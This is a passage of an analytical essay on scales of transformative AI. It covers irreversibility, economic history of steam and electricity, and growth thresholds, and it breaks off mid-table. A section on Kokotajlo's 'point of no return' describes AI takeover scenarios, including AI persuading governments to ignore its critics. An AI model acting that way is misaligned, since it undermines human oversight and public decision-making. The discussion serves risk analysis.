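Under a literal reading of "any motivated group", a change is reversible even if only the most powerful group could undo it. Suppose AI replaced the call centres that employed most of a town. The national government could perhaps bring the jobs back with enough money, but the residents could not. The change would count as reversible even if the government never acted. A definition based on whether the people affected could undo a change would count it as irreversible. The same problem arises with AI bias, because the people it harms can rarely retrain the model.

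It is also unclear whether the test for irreversibility depends on whether anyone actually wants to undo the change. If it does, harmless changes become some of the hardest to reverse because nobody cares enough to try, which would explain why QWERTY seems so secure. If the test assumes a group that badly wants the change undone, QWERTY looks reversible. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single day in 1967, after years of preparation and even though voters had rejected the idea in a referendum. A government equally determined to replace QWERTY could presumably do so too.

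If we assume that people have the will to reverse a change, too many changes count as reversible. The Khmer Rouge emptied Cambodia's cities in 1975, abolished money and closed schools, so a ruthless enough group can undo much of modern life. Few people would conclude that urban life is reversible, partly because it continued everywhere else and partly because Cambodians returned to their cities after the regime fell in 1979. To show that a change is reversible, a reversal therefore has to last and reach as far as the original change did.

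Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not specify how many years count as "long-lasting". The number affects whether a change is irreversible. If a country stopped training human translators, it could not restore the profession in five years but could probably do so in thirty. The number also affects who could tell. Nuclear weapons have shaped relations between states for 81 years, which is long enough to judge by the record. The language models that the public knows are only a few years old, so any claim that their effects will last a generation is a forecast. A claim such as "no government could undo this within thirty years without sacrifices its voters would reject" would at least specify the group, the period and the limit on sacrifices, so other people could dispute it.

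### When a later technology undoes the change

AI can reach the radically transformative level by reversing trends that people had thought practically irreversible, so a new technology can also change the level of an older one. For example, the scheme's model of a narrowly transformative technology is nuclear weapons. If a future defence could reliably stop every missile, states might discard these weapons, and the change they brought would no longer count as practically irreversible.

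More advanced AI might make changes caused by earlier AI reversible. Suppose machine translation ends the human profession, and years later AI tutors become good enough to train a competent translator in a few months. The loss of the profession would have been practically irreversible when people made their plans around it, but the tutors would make it reversible. The label "irreversible" should therefore come with the date of the judgment. This seems acceptable for policy, since a minister has to work with the means available now, but it means that a change labelled "irreversible" may become reversible later.

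The clause about trends that people had *thought* irreversible also makes the top level depend partly on how pessimistic people were beforehand. If economists had wrongly written off one declining region and correctly expected another to recover, AI that revived the first would have a better claim to the top level than AI that did just as much for the second. The requirement that the change equal a production revolution reduces this problem, since reviving a single region would not be enough.

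Radically transformative AI must also meet the criteria for transformative AI, so the reversal must be practically irreversible. AI that narrowed the gap between rich and poor countries only through payments that rich countries could cancel would not qualify on that ground, but AI that gave poor countries industries and skills that nobody could take away might.

### Irreversible change to a whole society

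Some writers have applied irreversibility to society as a whole, without separate levels. In a March 2024 post, Convergence Analysis, a research group that plans for different AI scenarios, defined transformative AI as "AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". This definition clearly borrows from the three-level scheme's definition of its middle level, which the post quotes.

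In the borrowed wording, "potential to lead to" becomes "causes", "practically irreversible" becomes "irreversible", and "most important aspects of life and society" becomes "all of society". Each change makes the definition stricter. But Convergence Analysis also takes the agricultural and industrial revolutions as "loose benchmarks". These belong to the scheme's top level, and the definition doesn't require change that large. Electricity caused significant changes that nobody expects to reverse, and it affected nearly all of society. A reader who had only the definition would probably conclude that AI as important as electricity qualifies, while one who had only the benchmarks would conclude that it doesn't.

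The word "causes" also fits awkwardly with the rest of the post, which stresses the difference between the date when developers create transformative AI and the date when it transforms society. That distinction is sensible, because organisations need time to adopt a system and change how they work. But if AI is transformative only once it causes irreversible change, a system that nobody has deployed is not yet transformative. The scheme avoids this problem by requiring only the potential to cause such change.

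Convergence Analysis suggests a practical sign that AI could transform society: it "automates a large fraction of current tasks". This is easier to observe than irreversibility, but employers could automate many tasks and then rehire people if the software disappointed them. A high rate of automation would be much better evidence of irreversibility if the old jobs, training and equipment had also disappeared.

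Other definitions on this scale leave irreversibility out. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024), in *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, use "transformative AI" for systems that could induce "significant and far-reaching transformations across civilization". They compare AI with a long list of turning points, from the control of fire to the internet, and requiring irreversibility might exclude some of them. The list includes space exploration, yet no one walked on the Moon in the fifty years after 1972. It also includes penicillin, whose benefits could shrink as bacteria become resistant.

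Penicillin is also a problem for the three-level scheme. Under the scheme, whether a change is irreversible depends on whether a motivated group could undo it. But an antibiotic can stop working without anyone wanting it to, so a change that no group could deliberately reverse might still not last.

Karnofsky's best-known wording does not mention irreversibility either, nor does a later one, quoted by Convergence Analysis, about AI powerful enough to bring humanity into "a new, qualitatively different future". The draft report on long-term AI governance is closer to the scheme because it requires practical irreversibility. Some writers in the field therefore make irreversibility a condition, while most of the others seem to assume that a large enough change implies it. That is reasonable for changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which people could hardly have undone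 easily, but it is much less safe for smaller ones.

### The point of no return

An irreversible outcome can be certain long before it happens. *The date of AI Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that people planning their work on AI risk should aim at the "point of no return", when they lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk, rather than the day AI takes political control of the world. That point could come years before any takeover, or before the usual economic signs of one.

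Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a developer has a superhuman AI agent that is still confined, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and competitors will soon release their own. In the second, weak and narrow AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion but has damaged public reasoning so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously. The last two involve AI well below human level. He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same idea, that people should focus on the time when they can still act. Ord compared the situation to climate change, whose effects arrive long after their cause.

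Practical irreversibility in the three-level scheme concerns a change to society, whereas Kokotajlo's point of no return concerns a particular group's influence over what happens next. A group could pass that point on a day when nothing in ordinary life had changed. Kokotajlo means "we AI risk reducers", a small community with limited power, while the scheme refers to any motivated group. AI risk researchers might therefore have lost their influence while a determined government could still change course.

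A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that he had treated the point of no return as a fact about the world, when it exists only relative to a class of interventions. The commenter gave the example of a falling ball and a net that can catch it only below a certain force. The point of no return is the moment when the ball becomes too fast for the net, so it would come later with a stronger net. Because the point depends on the net, it can't be used to decide how strong a net to get. Kokotajlo largely agreed, and replied that he had defined the point relative to a "we" with some present amount of influence.

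The commenter then argued that real influence is too complicated to have an identifiable point of no return. On this view, a pessimist about AI should think most of the loss lies in the past, some of it in events as remote as the ancient Greeks' failure to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss from today, so the point of no return is when most of the *remaining* influence is lost. His original post had also allowed that influence might fade over several years and might already be fading. The objection makes a precise date look unrealistic, but the practical advice still holds, since a plan that produces results only after one's influence has gone is a bad plan, however quickly that influence was lost. The same objection applies to "practically irreversible", which also depends on who is trying to reverse the change and with what means.

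Two months later, Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) argued that the point of no return could well come before AI speeds up the growth of the world economy. Speeding up the whole economy probably requires AI that is cheaper than human workers in many jobs, along with new products and factories to make them. Gaining political power might require only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An AI whose goals conflicted with ours could bring about the point of no return without first conquering anything, by persuading governments to keep ignoring its critics.

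Kokotajlo does not claim that these arguments are conclusive, and accepts that the point of no return might instead come years after growth accelerates. The disagreement is about whether the abilities that transform an economy arrive together with those that win political control, and whether each takes about as long to have its effect. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who expects both effects to come at the same time. In a later review of his post, he stood by it and said that most of the risk comes from scenarios in which the point of no return comes before growth accelerates. If he is right, productivity, the three-level scheme's main indicator of the middle level, could rise too late to serve as a warning.

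Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By his account, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies by 1700, and dominated the oceans. World economic growth was still roughly on its old trend and only picked up around 1850. He thinks that by 1700 non-Western peoples could do little to stop the West from dominating the world, though he warns against relying heavily on the analogy. Most of the colonised countries eventually won independence, mainly in the twentieth century. European rule therefore ended even though it was practically irreversible with the means available in 1700, but its economic effects have lasted longer.

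## Where is the line between an electricity-sized change and an industrial-revolution-sized one?

The radical level differs from the middle level in extremity, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define as the size of a change relative to its period. They put electricity below the line and the industrial revolution above it. The historical evidence supports this line fairly well for whole eras but much less well for individual technologies, which the scheme is meant to grade.

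### What the long-run charts show

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the world produces, and war-making capacity from 2000 BCE to the late twentieth century. The GDP estimates come from the economist Brad DeLong, and the war-making index comes from the historian Ian Morris. The scales are logarithmic, so growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line. Both lines bend sharply upwards around the industrial revolution, which means that growth sped up.

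They also cite Muehlhauser's measures of human well-being. Physical health, economic well-being, energy use and technological power all changed course at about the time of the industrial revolution. They conclude that no single technological transformation has had such a broad effect on all these measures.

This is good evidence that the industrial revolution was exceptional, but it doesn't show that electricity was a smaller change than steam. The first commercial power stations opened around 1880, when the lines were already rising steeply, and whatever electricity added is part of the same rise. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "industrial revolution" for both the arrival of steam and coal in Britain and the lasting growth that followed, up to the present. On that definition, electricity is part of the industrial revolution, so it will look smaller.

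War-making capacity is also a slightly strange measure for the top level, because developments in a single domain can change it radically. Nuclear weapons presumably raised it enormously, yet they are the scheme's model for the lowest level. The top level also requires broad change, which keeps nuclear weapons out of it.

The definition of the top level refers to "radical changes to the metrics used to measure human progress and well-being". This could mean that existing measures reach very different values, or that they stop being useful and people need new ones. The charts suggest that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone meant the first reading, and the second would put too many changes in the top level. American statisticians, for instance, began adjusting computer prices for improvements in quality, while British statisticians kept the traditional method. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in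 Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) reports that measured computer prices consequently fell 7.3 percentage points a year faster in the United States than in Britain from 1979 to 1989. That is a large change to a metric, but it does not make computing a new industrial revolution. The second reading is still a useful warning, because the old measures could miss much of AI's effect if it mostly created things that had no price before.

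### How much steam, electricity and computing added

Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian, estimated the contributions of all three technologies with growth accounting, which divides economic growth among its immediate sources. In its simplest form:

growth in output per worker = α × growth in capital per worker + growth in total factor productivity

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. Total factor productivity growth is what remains after accounting for the extra capital. It includes better technology, but also better organisation and measurement errors.

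Crafts estimates a single technology's contribution to growth by adding the effect of workers having more of the new equipment to the savings from the technology becoming cheaper. For example, between 1850 and 1870 the horsepower per worker of British stationary steam engines, which drove mills and mines, grew by 5.2% a year. Income from these engines made up about 1.2% of national income, so the extra horsepower contributed 1.2% of 5.2, or about 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. Cheaper steam power contributed another 0.06. Railways, which ran entirely on steam, added 0.26, for a total of 0.38.

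The figures below for steam and computing come from Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), and those for electricity come from his 2001 paper.

| Technology | Country | Period | Percentage points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.02 or less |
| | | 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| | | 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| | | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity | United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
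| | | 1919–29 only | 0.98 |
| Computing and communications | United States | 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| | | 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| | | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam had a smaller annual effect than electricity or computing, even at its peak. Crafts's figures for steam add up to a rise in British output per worker of a little under a quarter over 150 years. Electricity raised American output by nearly a fifth in 30 years, and computing raised output per worker by about 30% in under 30 years.

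Because extremity is relative to the period, it also matters what share of its period's growth each technology accounted for. In Crafts's 2001 paper, steam accounted for 24% of growth in income per head in Britain between 1830 and 1860, electricity for 28% in the United States between 1899 and 1929, and computing for 30% between 1974 and 1990. Steam still comes last on this measure, but the gap is much narrower.

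The comparison calls for caution because the American method of measuring computer prices raises computing's estimated contribution by almost 0.2 percentage points a year, and no similar price series exist for steam or electricity. Growth accounting also doesn't show how much slower growth would have been without a technology, because people would have invested in something else. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) emphasises the related problem that new technology creates opportunities for investment, so growth from technology and growth from investment are not really separate.

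The largest uncertainty is about spillovers, which don't appear in a technology's own figures. Electricity's spillovers account for 0.7 of the 0.98 points in the 1920s, when factories reorganised around machines with their own motors. For steam, Crafts relies on earlier historians who found few spillovers before 1850. Railways had little effect on where industry settled, because canals had already allowed cities like Birmingham and Manchester to grow. Inventors had also developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. Later spillovers were probably larger, for instance from steamships and more efficient engines that encouraged larger factories. When Crafts added a generous estimate of about 0.2 points for spillovers in 1780–1860, steam's contribution was still smaller than computing's.

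### What an observer would have seen in 1800

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. By 1800 Britain had about 35,000 horsepower of steam, compared with 120,000 of water power, and steam caught up only around 1830. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

Anyone following steam technology in 1830 could also have concluded that it was stalling. For a typical textile mill, one horsepower of steam cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and engines became slightly more expensive to buy. The annual cost then fell to £13.4 by 1850, £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910, mainly because high-pressure steam greatly reduced the coal an engine needed. High-pressure steam required better boilers, and engineers put much more effort into developing it after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it worked.

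Growth in the whole economy was also a weak early sign of the industrial revolution. Crafts's figures imply that British income per head grew by about 0.2% a year between 1760 and 1800, 0.5% between 1800 and 1830 and 1.1% between 1830 and 1860. At the first rate, income takes about 350 years to double, and at the last, about 63. Estimates for the centuries before 1760 are rougher, but they generally put average growth well below 0.5% a year. Growth from 1760 to 1800 may therefore have looked much like what came before, and no government was calculating it then. A panel in 1800 that required a clear jump in growth before declaring a revolution would have found none. The steam engine itself contributed only about a hundredth of a percentage point a year.

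The delay was shorter for later technologies. According to Crafts, electricity gave its main boost to American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened, while steam took about 80 years from Watt's engine. The abstract of the published article, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts steam's peak at about a hundred years. Both figures fit a peak in 1850–70, which was 81 to 101 years after Watt's patent. Computing took less time than either. Its effect in the 1970s and 1980s disappointed economists, and Robert Solow joked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected so much so soon.

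The reasons for these delays could apply to AI too. As the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* explains, technologies improve gradually, equipment takes time to become cheap, and firms take time to reorganise. DeLong, whose estimates Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone used in their chart, predicts in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (2025) that AI's productivity revolution will come as a series of small, cumulative changes.

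Even with hindsight, historians have disagreed about how sudden the Industrial Revolution was. In 1981, Charles Feinstein estimated that British total factor productivity growth rose from 0.2% a year before 1800 to 1.3% in the next thirty years. Crafts uses more recent estimates of only 0.3% for 1780–1831 and 0.75% after that. According to Crafts and Woltjer, corrections to the price index lowered the estimates of growth and discredited the older idea of a sudden "take-off". Historians still call it a revolution, presumably because its importance doesn't depend on the growth rate in its first decades.

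### Which technology gets the credit?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's 2021 draft does not compare the radical level to any single technology, because scholars do not widely agree on how much steam alone contributed to the industrial revolution. Three years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues dropped most of this caution. Their paper on the Intelligence Rising game associates the radical level with "the steam engine or farming" and describes both as general purpose technologies that led to production revolutions.

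Crafts concludes that steam's effect was never large enough to dominate nineteenth-century British growth, so an account based mainly on steam would be mistaken. He also cites the historian Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if Watt had not invented his engine. Robert Fogel, who studied American railways, concluded more generally that "no single innovation was vital for economic growth in the nineteenth century".

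Gruetzemacher and his colleagues could reply that steam *led to* the revolution without accounting for most of the growth during it. This is probably their best defence, since steam made railways possible, and railways changed much more than the cost of freight. But they would need a different kind of evidence to support it, about what would not have happened without steam. The textile inventions, at least, seem to have come about without steam.

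The other reply, from Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, is that AI may be a cluster of technologies. In the Intelligence Rising game, players can reach the radical level either with one goal-driven general AI system or with "Comprehensive AI Services", a collection of narrower systems that together do the same work.

If AI counts as a cluster, though, it should be compared with other clusters. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce a list of five technological transformations since 1770, drawn partly from Robert Ayres's work. Ayres identifies the two earliest, built on coal and steam, with the first industrial revolution. The next, from 1860 to 1900, combined steel, mechanised manufacturing, electric lighting, telephones and motors, and he treats it as a potential second industrial revolution. Electricity alone looks like a middle-level technology, but it is much less clear that the whole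 cluster belongs at that level.

Grouping technologies can also make their effect look much larger. Railways account for 0.26 of the 0.38 percentage points that steam contributed at its peak. Without railways, steam's highest contribution is 0.14, in 1870–1910. Similarly, someone who counts only language models as AI will measure a much smaller effect than someone who also counts chips, data centres and robots, and this choice could determine which level AI is judged to reach.

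### Is "general purpose technology" a useful category?

The scheme describes its middle level by analogy with general purpose technologies, so disagreements about that concept apply to the scheme too. The economic historian Alexander Field has questioned whether the concept is a useful way to think about technology at all. Its defenders accept that the literature contains inconsistencies, but they think economists need some way of treating technology as more than just a single number, such as total factor productivity in the formula above.

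Critics are suspicious of the term "general purpose technology" because of the range of things researchers have applied it to. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, note that these include electric dynamos, recombinant DNA, carbon nanotubes and 3D printing, among others. They think researchers were looking for the "next big thing" each time.

Predictions based on the concept have also had mixed success. One popular explanation for Britain's slower growth in the late nineteenth century was that steam was running out of uses and electricity had not yet arrived. But Crafts found that the growing use of stationary steam engines added 0.04 percentage points a year to industrial productivity in 1800–30 and 0.20 in 1870–1910, so steam was still spreading through industry when it was supposedly running out of uses.

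Vannuccini and Prytkova accept the concept but argue that AI doesn't fit it. They compare AI with five features of general purpose technologies:

- **General use.** They distinguish between having many uses and being widely used. In 2019, AI jobs were at most 2.4% of the vacancies in any American sector, and in a government survey for 2017, fewer than 3% of firms were using or testing any one AI technology.
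- **Encouraging invention elsewhere.** Electricity made it more worthwhile for other industries to invent things, whereas AI can take part in the inventing itself, for example by searching for new drugs.
- **Continued improvement.** AI improves quickly, but through joint progress in chips, data and algorithms, so it is hard to treat it as one improving technology.
- **Having no close substitute.** Most of what AI did in 2021, people or older software could also do.
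- **Delays in adoption.** With earlier technologies, the users needed time to adjust. With AI, the delays came mostly from producers, who had to gather data, hardware and skilled staff.

They conclude that AI is closer to a "large technical system", an infrastructure of connected parts, companies and rules, like the internet.

Their argument about general use is now weak, because their data predate generative AI and firms have adopted AI much more widely since. They considered that low adoption might be temporary, but thought AI was spreading as an infrastructure, so we could learn little about it from measures designed for a single technology.

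A more basic problem is that steam would also have failed several of these tests for a long time. In 1830, water power was a close substitute for steam and often cheaper, most of the economy did not use steam at all, and steam's progress had depended on better boilers and metalworking. Tests that would have excluded steam sixty years after Watt's patent are of little use for judging a technology as young as modern AI.

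A technology may also be both a general purpose technology and a large technical system. The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of large technological systems largely by studying electric power networks, and electricity is the standard example of a general purpose technology. Calling AI a large technical system therefore doesn't rule out the middle level, which requires broad and irreversible change but doesn't require AI to be a general purpose technology. The argument matters more for the scheme's main indicator, the productivity bonus, which may not follow the pattern of earlier technologies if AI spreads as infrastructure that companies add to their existing systems.

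### Changing how people invent

Vannuccini and Prytkova's point about invention may be the most useful for drawing the line. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021), Crafts argues that the essence of the industrial revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention" rather than rapid productivity growth at the time, and that this new method sped up technological progress in the long run. He thinks AI might be the basis for a fourth industrial revolution because it could make research and development more productive.

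The two sizes of change may differ in kind. A technology can raise the level of output, or it can permanently raise the rate at which output grows. According to *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), the light bulb only raised the level. Productivity growth sped up while people were buying light bulbs, then returned to its old rate once most buildings had them. General purpose technologies such as the dynamo have longer-lasting effects, but Crafts expects even these to fade once people have exhausted their uses. On this view, an electricity-sized change would be one large boost that eventually runs out, while an industrial-revolution-sized change would keep producing new boosts.

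On this account, the industrial revolution was important despite steam's small contribution because steam had successors, such as electricity and computing, and people kept getting better at finding them. This also fits the scheme's charts, which show a lasting change in the growth rate.

The distinction is not entirely clean, however. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, writes that general purpose technologies often involve a new method of invention, which would put some middle-level technologies on the industrial-revolution side of the line. Other writers draw the line elsewhere. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, writes that AI would bring change comparable to the industrial revolution if it replaced human labour in most domains.

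A test based on invention might detect a transformation earlier than one based on growth. English inventors took out several times as many patents in the 1790s as in the 1750s, so an observer in 1800 could have noticed a change even though the steam engine had barely affected the economy. But patents are only a rough guide, because their number also depends on the law and on how much inventors value legal protection. They may be a worse guide for AI, since software can draft more papers and patent applications without adding any ideas.

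## How do other scales of technological impact draw their lines?

The three-level scheme separates electricity from the industrial revolution by the size of the change each brought. Other writers use different tests, such as whether people still do the work, how long growth lasts or how fast the economy grows. Most of them put electricity below the top level, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do. They disagree much more about where to place AI and nuclear weapons.

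### A change in how people produce things

Garfinkel uses two nested tiers. The wider tier is general purpose technologies, and a few of these are also revolutionary technologies, which support "an especially fundamental transformation in the nature of economic production" (quoted by Convergence Analysis). His examples of revolutionary technologies are domesticated crops and the steam engine, which helped trigger the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

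Electricity belongs to the wider tier, alongside the digital computer, though it is less obvious why it isn't revolutionary. Convergence Analysis suggests that the agricultural and industrial revolutions both changed which tasks were worth a person's time, the first through farm tools and draught animals and the second through powered machinery. But it describes that machinery as "steam and electric powered machines", which groups electricity with steam. Separating the two requires treating electricity as a continuation of a change that steam had begun.

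Garfinkel thinks AI is starting to become a general purpose technology. Convergence Analysis reports his benchmark for a revolutionary one as "near-complete automation", which is stricter than his other condition, that AI replace human labour in most domains. AI that did nearly all office work but little building, cooking or nursing might meet the "most domains" condition, but it would clearly fall short of near-complete automation.

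Either version also needs a fixed list of tasks. Most people in 1800 worked on farms, and machines have since taken over most of what they did, yet people still work. Trammell and Korinek (2023) warn in their review of growth theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that counting today's tasks may greatly underestimate how far away full automation is, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing. They also think this can't continue forever, because humans have a finite set of abilities, and machines that had all of them could do any new task too. A benchmark based on abilities would therefore be more stable than one based on a list of current jobs, but harder to check.

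Garfinkel's tiers are simpler than the three levels because every revolutionary technology is also a general purpose technology, with no separate category for changes to one domain. The drawback is that they leave out nuclear weapons, which have few uses, and would leave out an AI system that mattered only for warfare. Garfinkel expects general purpose technologies to transform military and political life as well as the economy, usually gradually, but those effects are not part of his definitions. Crawford's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* nests technologies in a similar way, with small improvements such as a new machine tool at the bottom, electric power above them, and a few more fundamental changes at the top.

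### How long the growth lasts

Baily and colleagues classify inventions by what happens to productivity growth after people adopt them. The light bulb is their example of a one-off gain, while two other classes of invention have longer effects.

General purpose technologies such as the electric dynamo lead to further inventions, each of which produces its own temporary boost, and the boosts overlap. The original technology also keeps improving, so the productivity level that firms are moving towards keeps rising. This second effect can be large, as with computer chips. In 2007, a graphics chip cost about $1,163 for each trillion calculations it could do per second. By 2024, the figure for a comparable chip was about $20, a fall of about 21% a year.

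The other long-lasting class is "inventions of methods of invention", which make research more efficient. The compound microscope helped people observe things, the mainframe computer helped them analyse data, the printing press spread findings, and the corporate laboratory organised researchers.

Electricity is a clear general purpose technology here, since the dynamo is the model for the class. For generative AI, which produces text, images, code and similar outputs, Baily and colleagues conclude that it has the features of both long-lasting classes. They looked for three features of a general purpose technology:

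- **Wide adoption** was the hardest to establish. The US Census Bureau found that about 9% of firms used AI, while the consulting firm McKinsey found 72%. The Census Bureau had asked a representative sample about producing goods or services in the previous two weeks. McKinsey asked mostly large companies whether they used AI in any business function, including marketing.
- **Further inventions** were easier to find, such as coding assistants, better interfaces for robots and new ways of designing products.
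- **Continued improvement** was clearest. The cost of training a model of a given size had halved about every eight months.

Firms have adopted AI more widely since these figures, so the weakest part of the case has probably become stronger.

They thought the case for AI as a method of invention was strong, but their evidence was mostly about use. Scientists' share of requests to Anthropic's Claude was about seven times their share of employment, but tasks directly tied to scientific discovery made up only 0.9% of all requests. An early version of the paper also cited a study that claimed large gains in materials science, but they removed the citation after the researcher's own institution questioned the study. They wrote that credible evidence on research efficiency was still needed.

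The main advantage of this classification is that it explains why some technologies keep raising output long after their introduction. It also lets people classify AI without deciding whether artificial general intelligence is near, because Baily and colleagues consider AGI unnecessary for either class. But even the light bulb is not a pure case. They acknowledge in a footnote that demand for bulbs led to central power stations, which then supplied everything else that used electricity.

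The classes also give little indication of size, because Baily and colleagues adapt the broad list by Lipsey and his co-authors and have no higher class for its largest entries. Some inventions, such as printing and the computer, belong to two classes.

A general purpose technology might not visibly raise the growth rate. Baily and colleagues note that the benefits of earlier kinds of AI and information technology may be fading, in which case generative AI would have to match them just to keep growth where it is. Productivity would be higher than without generative AI, but the statistics would show no acceleration. This is also a problem for the three-level scheme, because its main indicator of the middle level is a pervasive rise in productivity.

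### What growth rate counts as transformative?

Growth economists have proposed more precise thresholds, but the thresholds differ enormously. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in an earlier version of *Economic growth under transformative AI*, cite a forecast by the consulting firm Accenture in which a doubling of growth in rich countries by 2035 was "a transformative effect". Their own review considers much more radical possibilities. They list four ways that AI could affect the growth of output:

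1. Growth slows, and may even become negative.
2. Growth rises permanently to a higher rate, as when the industrial revolution raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year.
3. Growth keeps accelerating without limit, which they call a Type I growth explosion.
4. Growth accelerates so quickly that output would become infinite at a finite date, a Type II growth explosion.

They accept that physics rules out both the last path and endless exponential growth. They mean that the economy could follow such a path for some time before land, energy or something else ran short.

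The industrial revolution is an example of the second path, so both explosions would go beyond the historical model for the radical level. Electricity isn't on the list, because it didn't move the economy to a new path. In 2023, Trammell and Korinek wrote that AI may be transformative in the sense of breaking one or both of two long-standing regularities, stable growth in output per person and a stable share of income going to workers. Electrification broke neither, since growth in the leading economies stayed at roughly 2% a year and workers kept about two-thirds of income. AI as important as electricity would therefore belong to the scheme's middle level but wouldn't be transformative in this sense.

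#### From an effect to a mechanism

In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI by what would cause the break in growth. They count AI as transformative if it makes capital, such as machines and software, a close enough substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own.

At present, machines need workers. If a firm keeps buying machines without hiring anyone, each extra machine adds less. If machines could do everything workers do, including building more machines, this limit would disappear. In the simplest case:

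output = A × K + B × L

Here K is the amount of capital and L is the number of workers. A is how much each unit of capital produces, and B is how much each worker produces. Suppose a machine can produce half its own value in a year, and the economy reinvests 40% of its output in new machines. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock of machines then grows by 20% a year, even if technology never improves. Output grows at nearly the same rate once machines produce most of it, and the share of income that goes to workers, B × L divided by total output, falls towards zero.

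Scarce land and natural resources would slow this down. Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy in which these receive a fixed 5% of income. If workers are fixed in number, long-run growth is then:

growth in output = growth in technology ÷ (1 − α)

where α is capital's share of income. With today's share of about 33%, a 1% annual improvement in technology produces growth of about 1.5% a year. If machines replaced workers and capital's share rose to 95%, the same improvement would produce growth of 20% a year. So even with limited resources, growth would be more than ten times as fast.

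This result applies to automating production. Automating research alone might do much less, because new ideas seem to become harder to find. Using a standard estimate of how quickly this happens, Trammell and Korinek calculate that automated research would raise the long-run rate of technological progress from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With 1% annual population growth, that would be an increase from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year. They also expect a temporary surge in research, and think growth could explode if research becomes harder more slowly than this estimate implies, as it may in software. Under the basic estimate, AI could be a very important method of invention in Baily and colleagues' sense without being transformative in Trammell and Korinek's.

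#### Two meanings of "explosive growth"

In 2021, the economist Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, according to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments. At that rate, the world economy would double in about 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Neither the industrial revolution nor electricity came near this threshold. Electricity added about half a percentage point a year to American growth in the early twentieth century.

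Davidson defines explosive growth by its rate, whereas Trammell and Korinek define growth explosions by acceleration. An economy growing at a steady 35% would be explosive under Davidson's definition, but under Trammell and Korinek's it would only have a permanently higher growth rate. Conversely, an economy growing at 4% could be on a Type I path if its growth rate were going to keep rising. Two forecasters may therefore give different probabilities for "explosive growth" while expecting the same future.

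Full automation wouldn't guarantee growth above 30% either. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that growth could rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20–30% a year. Most of that range is below Davidson's threshold, but a world economy growing at 20% would double in under four years and would look revolutionary to the people living in it. The 30% threshold seems useful for comparing models, but there is no reason to think that society would change fundamentally at exactly that point.

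Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, defines transformative AI as AI that would bring a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" if widely deployed, as quoted by Convergence Analysis. The definition includes no growth figure, although Epoch has taken part in the debate about explosive growth, which its then associate director discussed in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. The difference matters because the industrial revolution would meet Epoch's definition but fail a test of explosive growth.

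More recent work by economists includes smaller effects. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by AI developer Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model modest, substantial and extreme change between 2026 and 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. The upper end of that range is close to electricity's average contribution to US growth between 1899 and 1929. A boost as large as electricity's could therefore count as modest in this paper, although four years is too short for a full comparison.

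Growth thresholds are easier to check than judgments about society because governments already publish growth figures. But economists would need years of data to tell a permanent rise from a boom, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* notes that regulation could hold back growth by restricting AI. In that case, low growth would not show that the technology was weak.

The greater limitation is that growth figures leave out most of what governance researchers worry about. A government could use AI to suppress all opposition while the economy kept growing at 2%. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek describes a research agenda, written with Ajay Agrawal and Erik Brynjolfsson, that goes beyond growth to cover decision-making power, geopolitics, AI safety and human wellbeing.

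### How rare is a technology like this?

The statistician Nate Silver includes all of these effects in a single score. His "Technological Richter Scale", from the 2024 book *On the Edge*, runs from 1 to 10, and its upper half ranks inventions partly by how often something as important comes along. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* (2024), quotes the full scale:

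| Score | What it means | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | An idea that stays private or gets only as far as a patent or prototype | A family's method of brining chicken |
| 4–5 | An invention that sells, or is important in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos |
| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year | Post-it notes, the video recorder |
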